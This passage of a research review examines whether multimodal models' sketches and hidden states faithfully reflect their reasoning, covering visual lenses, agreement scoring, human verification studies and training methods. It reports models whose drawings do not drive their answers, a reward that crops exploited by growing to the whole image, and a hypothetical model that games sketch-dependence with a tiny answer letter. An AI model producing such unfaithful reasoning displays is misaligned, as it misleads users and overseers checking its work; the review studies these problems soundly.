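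They also wrote 16 two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", and kept those a model answered correctly without naming the object. From the hidden state at the last word of the description, the V-Lens drew the object in at least two thirds of the questions in each model. This figure is probably optimistic, because the word "webs" already suggests a spider. On a separate set of two-step questions, the average for three of the models was 33%, even though each question got at least 12 readings and one success was enough. Using the word itself in the request instead of its hidden state gave 3%, so most of the successes on this set came from the hidden state.

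In images drawn from the token just before Show-o2's answer, the object appeared less often at later layers, falling from 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 to 3 at layer 26 and none at layer 27. An object named in a plain sentence was still visible at layers 24 and 27 in all 15 cases, so the generator could draw from states at those layers. The natural explanation is that the model represents the spider while working out "eight" and then replaces it with the answer.

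A picture can also show something unrelated to the answer. When the researchers asked Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while copying an unrelated sentence, the hidden state at the word "the" in its copy produced a picture of a bicycle with all three seeds. No bicycle appeared when they asked the model to think about a rose or gave it no such instruction.

### Whether the drawing run adds the concept

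Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after the replacement can add information that the state did not contain. The state of "animal" might hold only "biggest land animal", and the drawing run could work out that this is an elephant. Bagel processes the state through 20 more layers, so it could easily do this. Show-o2 has only one layer left after the replacement and still drew the right object in 10 of 15 two-step questions, so later computation can't explain all the results.

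Readouts in words have the same problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested methods that translate hidden states into text. The better of two methods answered 64% of factual questions correctly using Llama 3's hidden states, but Llama 3 did equally well with only the original text. The translation may therefore repeat the input and fill in the rest from the translating model's own knowledge.

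That model's learned associations can also override the information in the hidden state. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a text about purple broccoli and then had it describe the hidden state of "broccoli", which it described as green. An image generator trained mostly on pictures of green broccoli might make the same mistake.

Agreement between a picture and a text-based lens is therefore useful evidence, because the logit lens skips the intermediate layers. The table shows the number of two-step questions in which each kind of readout found the unnamed object. A text readout succeeded if the object's name was among its ten likeliest words, and the table gives the best of the available text lenses:

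| Model | Description's last word, V-Lens | Description's last word, text | Best later token, V-Lens | Best later token, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 10 of 15 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Show-o2 | 10 of 15 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 10 of 14 | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8 of 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

In SenseNova-U1, the V-Lens and the text lenses both usually find the object after the description, mostly at formatting tokens just before the answer. This is good evidence that the concept is present there. At the description's last word, the V-Lens finds the object far more often than the text lenses do. It may be detecting concepts that they miss, or the model may be inferring those concepts during the drawing run. The scoring also favours the V-Lens, since its judges choose from a few options while a text lens ranks the whole vocabulary.

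HunyuanImage-3.0 has the opposite pattern at later tokens, with eight successes for text and one for pictures. So the model may be representing an elephant even when the picture doesn't contain one.

### Training a state to produce the right picture

This limitation is especially clear with pronouns. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", "it" means the sandwich, but if the second sentence is "He lit it", "it" means the candle. The V-Lens drew both referents correctly for 16 of 20 such pairs with Show-o2, 4 with SenseNova-U1, and none with Bagel or HunyuanImage-3.0. Yet Bagel and SenseNova-U1 usually gave the right referent when asked in words.

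Braun and colleagues therefore introduced *lens tuning*, which trains the state of "it" to produce the right picture. The target $z$ is a picture of the referent that the model drew itself. The generator $f$ has the same denoising task as in ThinkMorph's training, where $z_t$ is the picture mixed with noise $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(z_t, t, c(h_\theta)) - (\epsilon - z) \rVert^2$$

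Here $c(h_\theta)$ is the drawing request with the state of "it" inserted. Training updates only $\theta$, the parameters of small components added to the text layers before $R$, and leaves the generator frozen. The loss can therefore fall only if the state of "it" changes so that the generator draws the right object.

On new texts, the share of pairs with two correct pictures rose from 2% to 86% in Bagel, from 11% to 94% in SenseNova-U1 and from 6% to 86% in HunyuanImage-3.0. The share was lower, between 70% and 84%, when the verb that identified the referent was also new.

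The researchers compared lens tuning with other kinds of training. Text training taught the model to name the referent. Drawing training used the same target pictures but appended "A photo of it" to the text, so the model drew in the normal way. Word-state training used no pictures and made the state of "it" similar to the state of the referent's name. The first two columns for each model give the percentage of pairs with both pictures correct, and the third gives the percentage of texts for which the model named the right referent:

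| Training | Bagel, V-Lens | Bagel, drawing on request | Bagel, naming | SenseNova-U1, V-Lens | SenseNova-U1, drawing on request | SenseNova-U1, naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 0.8 | 77.9 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 82.9 |
| Text | 2.2 | 2.2 | 97.2 | 15.6 | 4.7 | 97.4 |
| Lens tuning | 86.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 | 94.2 | 14.6 | 91.8 |
| Drawing | 6.4 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 44.4 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| Word state | 67.8 | 6.4 | 53.7 | 85.3 | 10.2 | 5.0 |

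After text training, both models named the referent almost perfectly, but their V-Lens pictures hardly changed. The models can evidently answer without encoding the referent in the hidden state of "it" in a form the generator can draw. After word-state training, SenseNova-U1's pictures were right for 85% of pairs, but it named the referent in only 5% of texts. A correct picture therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use the concept in an answer.

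Lens tuning also makes the V-Lens less useful as independent evidence. A correct picture from a tuned model may only show that the training worked, because the researchers trained the hidden state on the same readout they then used to test it.

### Whether the trained state affects the answer

Lens tuning changed some answers. Braun and colleagues wrote 80 short stories in which an event either changes an object or leaves it as it was. In one example, a slice of white bread either spends three minutes in the toaster or stays in its bag, and the question is whether it is now white or brown. They trained the hidden state of the word "bread" in the question on pictures of the correct outcome. Show-o2's accuracy on these same stories rose from 36.3% to 49.6%. After training on pictures of the wrong outcome, its accuracy was 34.6%, so the content of the pictures seems to have mattered. In HunyuanImage-3.0,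 correct pictures raised accuracy from 40.0% to 50.8%, but wrong ones raised it too, to 47.5%, so most of that gain may have come from the training itself, regardless of what the pictures showed.

They then transplanted states between two versions of Show-o2, using a second set of 56 stories. While the original model read a question, they replaced the subject word's state at every layer with the state from a tuned model that had read the same text. The original model's correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49. The transplant gave the original model 21% to 39% of the tuned models' gain in preference for the right option.

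The answer therefore depends on the subject word's states, but the transplant replaced them entirely, including any information the picture doesn't show. The experiment also didn't include a transplant from a model trained on different pictures, which would have helped isolate the pictured content. Replacing only the state entering layer 27 hardly changed the preference, and the number of correct answers was 40. In Show-o2, the V-Lens generates its pictures from this state. The improvement must have come from the subject word's states at earlier layers, since other words have little opportunity left to use its state by the last layer.

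A more direct test would change one concept within a state and leave the rest alone. Huang and Wang (2026) did this in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, using a different tool, also called V-Lens, that reads image states as words. By altering the part of a state associated with a concept, they could redirect answers to questions that needed several reasoning steps. This supports the idea that models use some of the concepts a lens can find, but it doesn't establish the same for pictures, because the readouts were words.

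### Comparing V-Lens pictures with deliberate sketches

Nobody seems to have compared V-Lens pictures with sketches that a model drew as part of its reasoning. The closest evidence is in the table above, which includes drawings made on request. After lens tuning, Bagel's V-Lens pictures were right for 86% of pairs and its requested drawings for 9%. Drawing training reversed the pattern. Two pictures from the same generator can therefore reflect different information. But the model made the requested drawings after reading a text, not as steps towards an answer.

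A proper comparison looks feasible. SenseNova-U1.5, the model used in *Oddin*, alternates between text and intermediate images, and ThinkMorph is built on Bagel. Suppose such a model sketches a polar bear when asked about the biggest land animal, then answers "Africa". If the V-Lens drew an elephant from the state just before the answer, the model probably reached "Africa" through the elephant rather than the sketch. Applying the V-Lens just before the sketch could also indicate whether the model already represented an animal. Researchers could then replace the sketch and check whether the V-Lens picture and the answer both change.

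A match between the two pictures would be harder to interpret because both would come from the same generator and could share its errors. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers diagnose AI image models with aphasia-like disorder, develop self-healing framework* describes how a unified model can recognize that a beach is on the left and the waves are on the right, then draw them the other way round. The V-Lens is also unproven for numbers and spatial relations. For now, the comparison would suit questions about objects better than mazes, where ThinkMorph's answers depended most clearly on its sketches.

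## What people and judge models can read from a sketch

Most of the tests so far need access to a model's reasoning or hidden states. A user sees only the drawing and the answer, and must decide from those whether to believe the answer. A few teams have scored narrow properties of sketches, such as whether Latent Sketchpad's drawings preserve the walls of a maze. Collins and colleagues went further and measured what a reader could infer from SketchVLM's strokes and the drawings of three other systems.

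### Scoring agreement

As described earlier, agreement is how often a judge model that sees only the annotated image infers the answer the system stated. The judge here was Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, and a match counted whether or not the stated answer was correct. The scores are percentages:

| System | VPCT | Ball Drop | Maze | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SketchVLM with GPT-5 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
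| SketchVLM with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 100.0 | 98.5 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 93.0 | 41.4 | 80.3 | 71.6 |
| ThinkMorph | 54.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| ViLaSR | 32.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 28.6 |

A judge that guessed at random would match about 33% of answers on VPCT and about 25% on Ball Drop, the two falling-ball tasks, and about 50% on mazes.

Nano Banana Pro edits images but writes no answer, so Gemini-3-Pro-Preview looked at each edited image and answered for it. Its score therefore measures how often two models read the same picture the same way, and on Ball Drop they usually didn't. ViLaSR's 8.2% on mazes is far below chance. Its drawings may usually have pointed to the opposite answer, which could happen if it called nearly every path valid while drawing lines through walls. That would also fit its accuracy of about 50% on this task. Or the judge may often have found no answer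 in the drawing.

The judge needs the underlying image to see which container a line reaches, so it could have solved the puzzle without using the strokes. A judge that did this perfectly would agree with a model exactly as often as the model was right. With SketchVLM, GPT-5 was right on 70.0% of VPCT questions and 68.5% of Ball Drop questions, but the judge agreed with it 99% of the time on both, so the judge must have been following the drawings. The maze scores are less clear because both models' accuracy was higher than their agreement, and the judge could have reached many of its answers from the maze alone.

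Collins and colleagues also inspected 101 maze cases in which the judge's answer didn't match the written answer. For Gemini, 72.4% of the mismatches came from confusing sketches, with unnecessary strokes or exaggerated curves. For GPT-5, 51.2% were real contradictions between the sketch and the written answer. The judge had misread a clear sketch in 19.0% of the Gemini cases and 34.9% of the GPT-5 cases. The team concludes that the agreement scores are conservative, but that doesn't quite follow, because they inspected only mismatches. With two possible answers, a judge that misreads a contradictory sketch will often produce a false match.

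### What "faithful" means here

Collins and colleagues use "faithful" to mean only that a drawing matches the text answer. But they also conclude from the agreement and quality scores that the drawings give users a dependable way to check a model's reasoning. That claim is much stronger, and the agreement scores don't support it.

On VPCT, GPT-5 gave the wrong container for about 30 of the 100 images, but its sketch disagreed with its answer for only one. So for nearly all the wrong answers, the judge read the same wrong container from the sketch. We would expect this whether GPT-5 traced the path badly and read its answer off the end, or chose a container first and then drew a line to it.

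In a manual check of 100 VPCT sketches from each model, 56% of GPT-5's sketches were free of errors, compared with 91% of Gemini's. In 28% of GPT-5's sketches the ball's path crossed a wall, in 10% it broke the laws of physics, for example by changing direction in midair, and in 6% it did both.

### Scoring quality

Agreement says little about whether a drawing is any good, so the team also had the judge rate each one from 1 to 5. For the ball tasks, a 5 means no errors, a 4 means one minor error, such as slightly clipping a wall, and a 1 means several critical flaws or no sketch at all. Three volunteers used the same scale on a sample of drawings and gave 2,250 ratings in total. As a further check, the team used a second judge model, Kimi K2.6. These are the mean ratings:

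| System | People | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SketchVLM with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 4.14 | 3.70 | 3.93 |
| SketchVLM with GPT-5 | 3.70 | 2.26 | 3.26 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 3.08 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| ViLaSR | 1.74 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| ThinkMorph | 1.24 | 1.63 | 1.87 |

People preferred GPT-5's sketches to Nano Banana Pro's, while both judge models ranked Nano Banana Pro's higher. People's scores for GPT-5 are probably more accurate. If 56% of its VPCT sketches had no errors and so deserved a 5, its mean on that task should be at least 3.24, even if every other sketch got the lowest score of 1 (0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 1). People gave it a mean of 3.18, and Gemini-3-Flash gave it 1.83.

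The team measured how closely the raters agreed with quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared gap between two raters' scores for the same sketch}}{\text{mean squared gap after shuffling one rater's scores}}$$

If the squared gap averages 0.4 and shuffling the scores raises it to 2.5, kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.5 = 0.84. The team found the same average kappa between pairs of people. Between people and Gemini-3-Flash, kappa was 0.51, so the squared gap was about half of what shuffled scores would give. The judge was too harsh on average, but it also missed some serious errors, particularly paths that went through walls.

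People agreed less about mazes with an invalid path. One volunteer's kappa with the other two was 0.50 and 0.53 on these mazes, compared with about 0.9 on mazes with a valid path. The rubric may be part of the reason, because a line through a wall is an error when the proposed path is valid, but a good sketch of an invalid path may cross the wall to show where the path fails. A user who wants to catch mistakes would have to make the same distinction.

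The volunteers rated drawings but did not have to infer answers from them, so agreement as judged by human readers has not been measured, apart from the team's own inspection of the mismatches.

### Sketches that explain image classifiers

The largest study of how people read machine-made sketches as explanations concerns a different kind of system. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, explain the output of image classifiers, which assign a label such as "happy" or "angry" to a photograph of a face. The classifier first predicts which facial movements are present, such as a raised cheek, and uses them to predict the label. A separate process then draws the face in 24 curved strokes, starting from lines in the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the prediction. It adjusts the strokes to minimize

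$$L = -\cos(z_s, z_x) - \lambda_t \cos(z_s, z_y) + \lambda_\kappa\, \kappa(s)$$

Here $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ are the vectors that the model CLIP assigns to the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label. The cosines measure how similar the vectors are, and the last term penalizes sharply curved strokes. The classifier never uses the sketch, so these drawings aren't intermediate sketches. Zhang and colleagues call the method "rationalization" and say it does not reveal the classifier's inner mechanism.

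The middle term also pushes the drawing towards the classifier's label, even when that label is wrong, such as "angry" for a sad face. The push is weak, since $\lambda_t$ is 0.1 and drops to zero for the last 30% of the steps, but it makes the sketch a poor tool for noticing that mistake.

In the controlled study, 176 people each looked at 72 images, with each image shown for between 33 and 167 milliseconds. They then named the expression and picked out the facial cues they had seen. At 33 milliseconds, people matched the classifier's label more often with SketchXplain's sketches or plain outlines than with the photograph. With more time, they matched it most often with the photograph. At display times above 33 milliseconds, people recalled more of the relevant cues from SketchXplain's sketches than from outlines, ordinary computer-made sketches, or heat maps of the important pixels.

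This is good evidence that people can read the sketches quickly. However, the participants were selected for that ability, since 290 of the 466 recruits failed a screening test that included interpreting the drawings. Participants also had to recognize the expression a picture conveyed, without deciding whether the classifier was right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure people's ability to find the classifier's errors.

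They also interviewed 15 people, five of them with a background in art or design, about sketches of dogs, other land animals and vehicles. Participants said the sketches were easier to remember than photographs and drew attention to a few telling features, such as a giraffe's neck and horns. One complained that important lines were missing. Another thought sketches could help people understand AI by "showing the thought and idea process". However, a separate process drew the strokes after the classifier had chosen its label.

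Ratings of how interpretable something looks have a similar weakness. In *SketchThinker-R1* (Zhang, Zhou and Zheng, 2026), five people rated the reasoning of two models on 20 questions. The "sketch-style" reasoning scored 4.25 out of 5, and ordinary reasoning scored 3.95. Both models had answered all 20 questions correctly, so the study didn't test whether raters could catch wrong answers. The "sketches" were short numbered lists in words, so the ratings aren't evidence about drawings.

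### Finding errors in a written solution

Collins and colleagues argue that users find blocks of text hard to verify, and they cite an experiment that asked people to find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to school maths problems. One problem was to find the area of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long.

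Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The baseline was ordinary text. The other three were interactive, and presented the same steps as highlighted text, as lines of code, or as a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose links are operations. Students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong:

| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
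|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. None of the pairwise differences in time was statistically significant. (The paper reports exactly the same overall test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the pairwise comparisons are a better guide.)

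The graph had the best scores, but its lead in verdicts over the other interactive formats was not significant. All three interactive formats added a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities, which could explain most of the benefit. The results therefore support clearer layout more than pictures. The graphs were also redrawn from finished written solutions with mistakes planted in advance, rather than drawn by a model while solving the problem.

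A larger limitation is that nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Asking students to identify the wrong step makes that strategy less useful, but the study still provides very little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions. Each student saw only one, which gives about 31 such judgments per format. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced design would have needed 18 solutions per person, and they worried that students would tire.

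### Over-trust

Collins and colleagues warn that users may over-trust a sketch, accepting a wrong answer because of it that they would otherwise have questioned. They recommend checking the annotations carefully in medical, legal, financial and safety-critical work, but they don't measure over-trust. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their interactive formats encourage more appropriate reliance, because students found more errors with them. But those students were told to look for errors and met them constantly. A user who expects the model to be right may be much less critical.

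None of these studies had people or a second model use a model's own sketches to catch its wrong answers. The closest evidence that sketches can mislead people comes from two small studies by Zhang and colleagues, in which participants thought aloud as they looked at the pictures. One participant found that an outline made a surprised face look happy. In an ordinary computer-made sketch, a line cut a skin lesion in half, and another participant took this as a possible sign of asymmetry, one of the criteria for melanoma. But a SketchXplain drawing helped one participant realize that a face was angry, not happy.

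In the SketchVLM results on VPCT, GPT-5's sketch and answer disagreed only once. A user who distrusted an answer only when the sketch pointed to a different one would therefore catch at most one of the model's 30 or so wrong answers.

Looking for flaws in the drawing could work better, but it would also flag some correct answers. About 44% of GPT-5's VPCT sketches had a visible error, while only about 30% of its answers were wrong. Even if every wrong answer came with a flawed sketch, a user who rejected every answer with a flawed sketch would reject about 14 correct answers per 100 questions. The number could be higher, since the published error counts don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

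### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would show people a problem and a model's answer, with or without its sketch, and ask them whether the answer is right. Half of the answers should be wrong. Ball Drop could supply the examples, since GPT-5 with SketchVLM got about 62 of the 198 images wrong.

The study should use the same answers whether the sketch is shown or hidden. If researchers compared GPT-5 with drawing and GPT-5 without it, the answers would differ, and some mistakes might be easier to spot than others. SketchVLM puts its strokes on a separate layer, so researchers can easily hide the sketch without changing the answer. Each participant would see each problem only once, with the sketch shown or hidden at random.

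The main results would be the hit rate $H$, the share of wrong answers that people reject, the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of right answers that they reject, and the time they take. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well people tell right from wrong, $d'$, and a measure of how reluctant they are to reject anything, $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

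The function $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0. Suppose that people reject 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones without sketches, but 45% and 10% with them. Then $d'$ goes from 1.09 without sketches to 1.16 with them, and $c$ goes from 0.29 to 0.70. People's ability to tell right from wrong has hardly changed, but they have become more trusting and now miss more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy falls only from 70% to 67.5%, which would not reveal most of this change.

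Three additions would help explain the results. Participants could give their own answer before seeing the model's, which would show how often a sketch leads them to abandon a correct one. Another group could see sketches drawn by a program to fit the stated answer. If these were just as persuasive, people would be responding to the presence of a drawing rather than to anything it revealed about the model. A further group could see only one wrong answer in ten, which is closer to ordinary use of a good model and would test whether people stop checking when errors are rare.

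Mazes would be a useful second task because a sketch can prove the answer correct. An unbroken line from the start to exit A proves that A is reachable, even if the model never used the line to choose its answer. A plausible path for a falling ball is weaker evidence, because the reader still has to judge how the ball would bounce. Sketches might therefore help people more with mazes than with falling balls.

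It would be easy to give a second model the same test. The model would also need to be tested without sketches, since a strong model may solve the puzzle unaided. Gemini-3-Flash's ratings suggest that a model would miss some paths drawn through walls, but an ordinary program could find them from SketchVLM's coordinates.

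## Training models to rely on their sketches, or to do without them

*How and What to Imagine?* points out that a model can learn to draw good sketches and give right answers without using the sketches to reach those answers. In training like ThinkMorph's, the losses for the sketch and for the answer can both fall while the model works out the answer from the original image alone.

Rewarding right answers leaves the same gap. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can strengthen strategies that ignore the image if they are enough to earn the reward. It proposes choosing tasks that the model can learn but can't solve without the visual step.

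### Hiding part of the input from the answer

View Dropout, the method in *How and What to Imagine?*, makes the visual step necessary by changing what information the model can use when it answers. Each question requires combining two photographs that show overlapping parts of a room, for example to say which side of the sofa the lamp is on. Before answering, the model draws a panorama that joins the two views, a view of the room from above, or the two photographs with matching objects marked.

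During training, View Dropout picks one photograph at random and blocks the answer tokens from attending to a rectangle covering half of it. The helper picture's tokens can still attend to both photographs in full, so information about the blocked region reaches the answer mainly through that picture. A little may also leak through the visible patches, which have already exchanged information with the blocked ones in the vision encoder. The blocking starts after 500 of the 7,000 training steps, applies to every example from step 2,000, and is not used at test time.

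The researchers trained Bagel on about 8,000 questions about computer-generated rooms. These are the accuracies in percent on similar rooms and on five benchmarks from outside the training data:

| Training | Similar rooms | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 80.6 | 35.1 |
| Panorama, ordinary training | 85.2 | 37.6 |
| Panorama, View Dropout | 84.0 | 40.0 |
| View from above, ordinary training | 84.3 | 37.3 |
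| View from above, View Dropout | 83.1 | 38.0 |
| Matched objects, ordinary training | 85.4 | 35.2 |
| Matched objects, View Dropout | 85.3 | 36.1 |

The gain for panoramas on the other benchmarks is 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.7), but it depends heavily on the settings. Five other settings gave lower accuracy than the 37.6% from ordinary training: 32.6% when the researchers hid 30% of a photograph instead of half, 36.5% when they hid 80%, 35.6% when they hid scattered patches, 36.8% when they hid parts of both photographs, and 33.7% without the gradual start. The researchers cite accuracy on these same benchmarks as the reason for their choice of settings, so the 2.4-point gain may be an overestimate.

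A second model, SenseNova-U1, scored 2.5 points higher with View Dropout than with ordinary training on panoramas. But on the four benchmarks where the comparison was possible, the View Dropout version scored only half a point higher than a version trained to answer directly.

The study did measure dependence after training. Each model drew its panorama as usual, but the researchers blocked its access to the panorama when it answered. The model trained with View Dropout lost more accuracy than the ordinary model on three of four benchmarks, while the ordinary model's accuracy hardly changed. On MMSI, a benchmark of 1,000 spatial questions, the only significant loss was 10.1 points on questions about measurement, such as which of two objects is wider ($p = 0.025$). With six categories tested, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about one time in seven. However, a panorama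 should help with measurement more than with most of the other categories.

Blocking the picture is equivalent to removing it just before the model answers. It shows that the answer depends on something in the panorama, but not that it depends on the layout a person would see there. Moving the lamp to the other side of the sofa in the panorama would test that.

### Rewarding crops that contain the answer

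Liu and colleagues train a model whose visual steps are zoomed crops rather than drawings. They blamed the training rewards for the poor crops in DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, so they changed the reward. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives only the crops from an attempt and tries to answer the question. The sufficiency reward $r_s$ is 1 if the judge answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

On its own, this reward has an easy exploit, since a crop of the whole image is always sufficient. When Liu and colleagues tried it, the crops grew to cover the entire image and training became unstable. They therefore multiply it by a second term, $r_m$, which favours small crops:

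$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\text{average image tokens per attempt}}{\text{image tokens in this attempt}}$$

$r_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a correct answer, $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards correct formatting, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The average is taken over all attempts at the same question. If that average is 400 image tokens, an attempt whose crops use 200 has $r_m = 2$, and one whose crops use 800 has $r_m = 0.5$. If the crops are not sufficient, the product is zero whatever their size.

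The table compares the resulting model with Pixel-Reasoner, whose training procedure it builds on. Sufficiency is the percentage of questions that GPT-4o could answer from the crops, and the other columns give the change in accuracy, in points, after the researchers corrupted the crops or the text:

| Benchmark | Sufficiency, Pixel-Reasoner | Sufficiency, new reward | Wrong crops, Pixel-Reasoner | Wrong crops, new reward | Wrong text, Pixel-Reasoner | Wrong text, new reward |
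|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench | 41.0 | 75.9 | −1.64 | −3.66 | −8.20 | −17.80 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 41.6 | 51.4 | −0.14 | −0.63 | −4.51 | −17.80 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 34.0 | 44.7 | −0.55 | −1.66 | −3.16 | −16.88 |

The crops became much better, but the answers depended on them only slightly more. The effect of wrong crops was significant only on V\* Bench, where the $p$-value of 0.016 implies that seven answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The answers also came to depend more on the text. On V\* Bench, wrong text did about five times as much damage as wrong crops in both Pixel-Reasoner and the new model. As before, the test missed any influence a crop had through later text.

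This result makes sense because the reward requires the judge to be able to answer from the crops but doesn't require the model to answer from them. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between their measures of how faithful the visual steps were and the model's accuracy. They argue that better crops are still worth having because a person can inspect the evidence. That is true as long as the person doesn't assume that the model relied on it.

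### Scoring each passage between text and picture

Rewarding only the final answer gives every step the same credit. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* therefore adds a separate reward for each intermediate picture, based partly on whether the model carried out the intended drawing correctly. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* also scores how well the model reads the picture afterwards.

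Its method, MoTiF, compares three states of the problem at each step $i$: the state the text asks for ($\hat{w}_i$), the state the picture shows ($w_i^V$) and the state the next piece of text describes ($\tilde{w}_i$). With $d$ as a measure of difference and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MT}} = \sum_i \left[\alpha\, d(\hat{w}_i, w_i^V) + \beta\, d(w_i^V, \tilde{w}_i)\right]$$

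In the small maze, suppose the text specifies a marker in the top-left cell, the picture shows it in the centre, and the next text places it at the top left. If $d$ counts moves between cells, the distance in each term is 2, so the loss is 4 with both weights set to 1. The two pieces of text agree only because the second does not reflect the picture. In the published example, a model drew a path through walls and then wrote that the path hit no walls.

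In practice, the researchers use a judge model's verdicts instead of counting moves. They train Bagel in two stages, separately for each of four kinds of puzzle:

1. *Reading*. They replace a correct picture in a worked solution with a wrong one. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, writes a continuation that notices the error and either orders a new drawing or carries on from what the picture should have shown. Bagel learns to imitate the text but not the wrong picture.
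2. *Drawing*. Bagel receives the correct steps up to a drawing instruction and generates 16 pictures. The judge compares each with the correct picture, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that match.

Average accuracy rose from 25.4% for untrained Bagel to 67.2% after the first stage and 71.0% after the second. The study doesn't report a version of Bagel trained only on ordinary worked solutions, so much of the first gain could come from practice on these puzzles. The researchers say that no training signal depends on whether the final answer is correct, but the model also learns to imitate the correct answers at the end of the worked solutions. The 3.8-point gain from the second stage is easier to interpret. In that stage, the judge's score for drawing what the text asked for rose from 64.7% to 70.9%, while the score for reading the picture fell from 65.5% to 64.5%.

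The study did not test whether answers depend on the sketches, and the training would complicate such a test. The model has learned to detect some wrong sketches and continue as if they had been drawn correctly. If a researcher replaced a sketch and the answer stayed the same, the model might have ignored the sketch or processed it and rejected it. The text that follows could help distinguish the two, since the model has learned to write what is wrong with a sketch when it rejects one. Resistance to wrong sketches is desirable in a product, so strong dependence on sketches isn't always the right goal.

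### Practising with pictures before answering questions

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkMorph-SSL*, first tested whether a model needs this training or only needs to be made to draw. On 500 spatial questions, Bagel scored 47.4% when it reasoned in text and 41.2% when they forced it to generate a picture first. When they replaced its picture with a correct one, accuracy rose only to 42.0%, a gain of four questions, so bad drawing explains little of the loss. The main problem was that Bagel didn't use what the picture showed, as Zeller and colleagues had found for newer models on some of their puzzles. Forced drawing also lowered accuracy on MMSI from 29.0% to 27.2% and made no difference on V\* Bench.

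The first stage of their remedy trains the model without questions. The model receives a damaged image, such as a scrambled, greyed-out or rotated photograph. It describes what it sees, generates the restored image, and describes the result. Because the restored image is the original, the researchers could make 270,896 examples without designing a task for each. The second stage uses 180,490 worked examples with questions, in which each picture comes before the reasoning that uses it. The prompt used to write these examples forbids revealing the answer early. This addresses a problem with the original ThinkMorph, which often wrote its answer before it drew.

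The full training raised Bagel's average over twelve benchmarks by 11.33 points, compared with a baseline in which Bagel reasoned in text with a limit of 4,000 tokens. This baseline inflates the gain because many of its attempts on the hardest benchmarks ended without an answer. Compared with Bagel answering directly, the average gain is about 9.1 points, with no gain on four of the twelve benchmarks. On SpatialViz, for example, the trained model scored 33.2%, compared with 13.0% for the baseline and 33.6% for direct answers.

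The evidence for the practice stage is better. Among models given the same second stage of training, those that had practised scored an average of 6.49 points higher on three benchmarks. The order of training mattered, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller experiment on MindCube, a benchmark about combining views of a scene, models that practised first scored 66.6%, while models trained on a mix of the two kinds of example scored about 57%.

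Gu and colleagues say that the trained model uses its pictures to reason, but they didn't test this by changing the pictures. The model decides whether to draw. On MMSI questions that it attempted both ways, it was right in 31.3% of attempts with a picture and 18.5% without. They acknowledge that this can't show that the picture caused the difference. They also found that 67.8% of attempts with a seriously flawed picture were wrong, compared with 47.4% of those without such a flaw, but harder questions could produce both bad pictures and bad answers. In one case, the panorama left out a desk and duplicated a sofa, and the model gave the wrong direction. We would expect this if the answer came from the picture, but it is a single example.

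### Dependence without faithfulness

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, so that changing the sketch always changed the answer, the sketch could still be a poor account of the reasoning. In the small maze, a model could work out internally that the exit is A, write a tiny A in the corner of its picture, and then read the letter. The picture would be as small as possible, anyone could get the right answer from it, and replacing the A with a B would change the model's answer. But the picture would reveal nothing about how the model found the exit.

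Liu and colleagues' reward is fairly safe from this trick because a crop can contain only what is in the image. The same reward would favour the letter over a full drawing of the route if it were applied to generated drawings. View Dropout and MoTiF offer more protection because they train the model to match a correct picture of the scene or the current step, and a picture with only a letter on it would match poorly.

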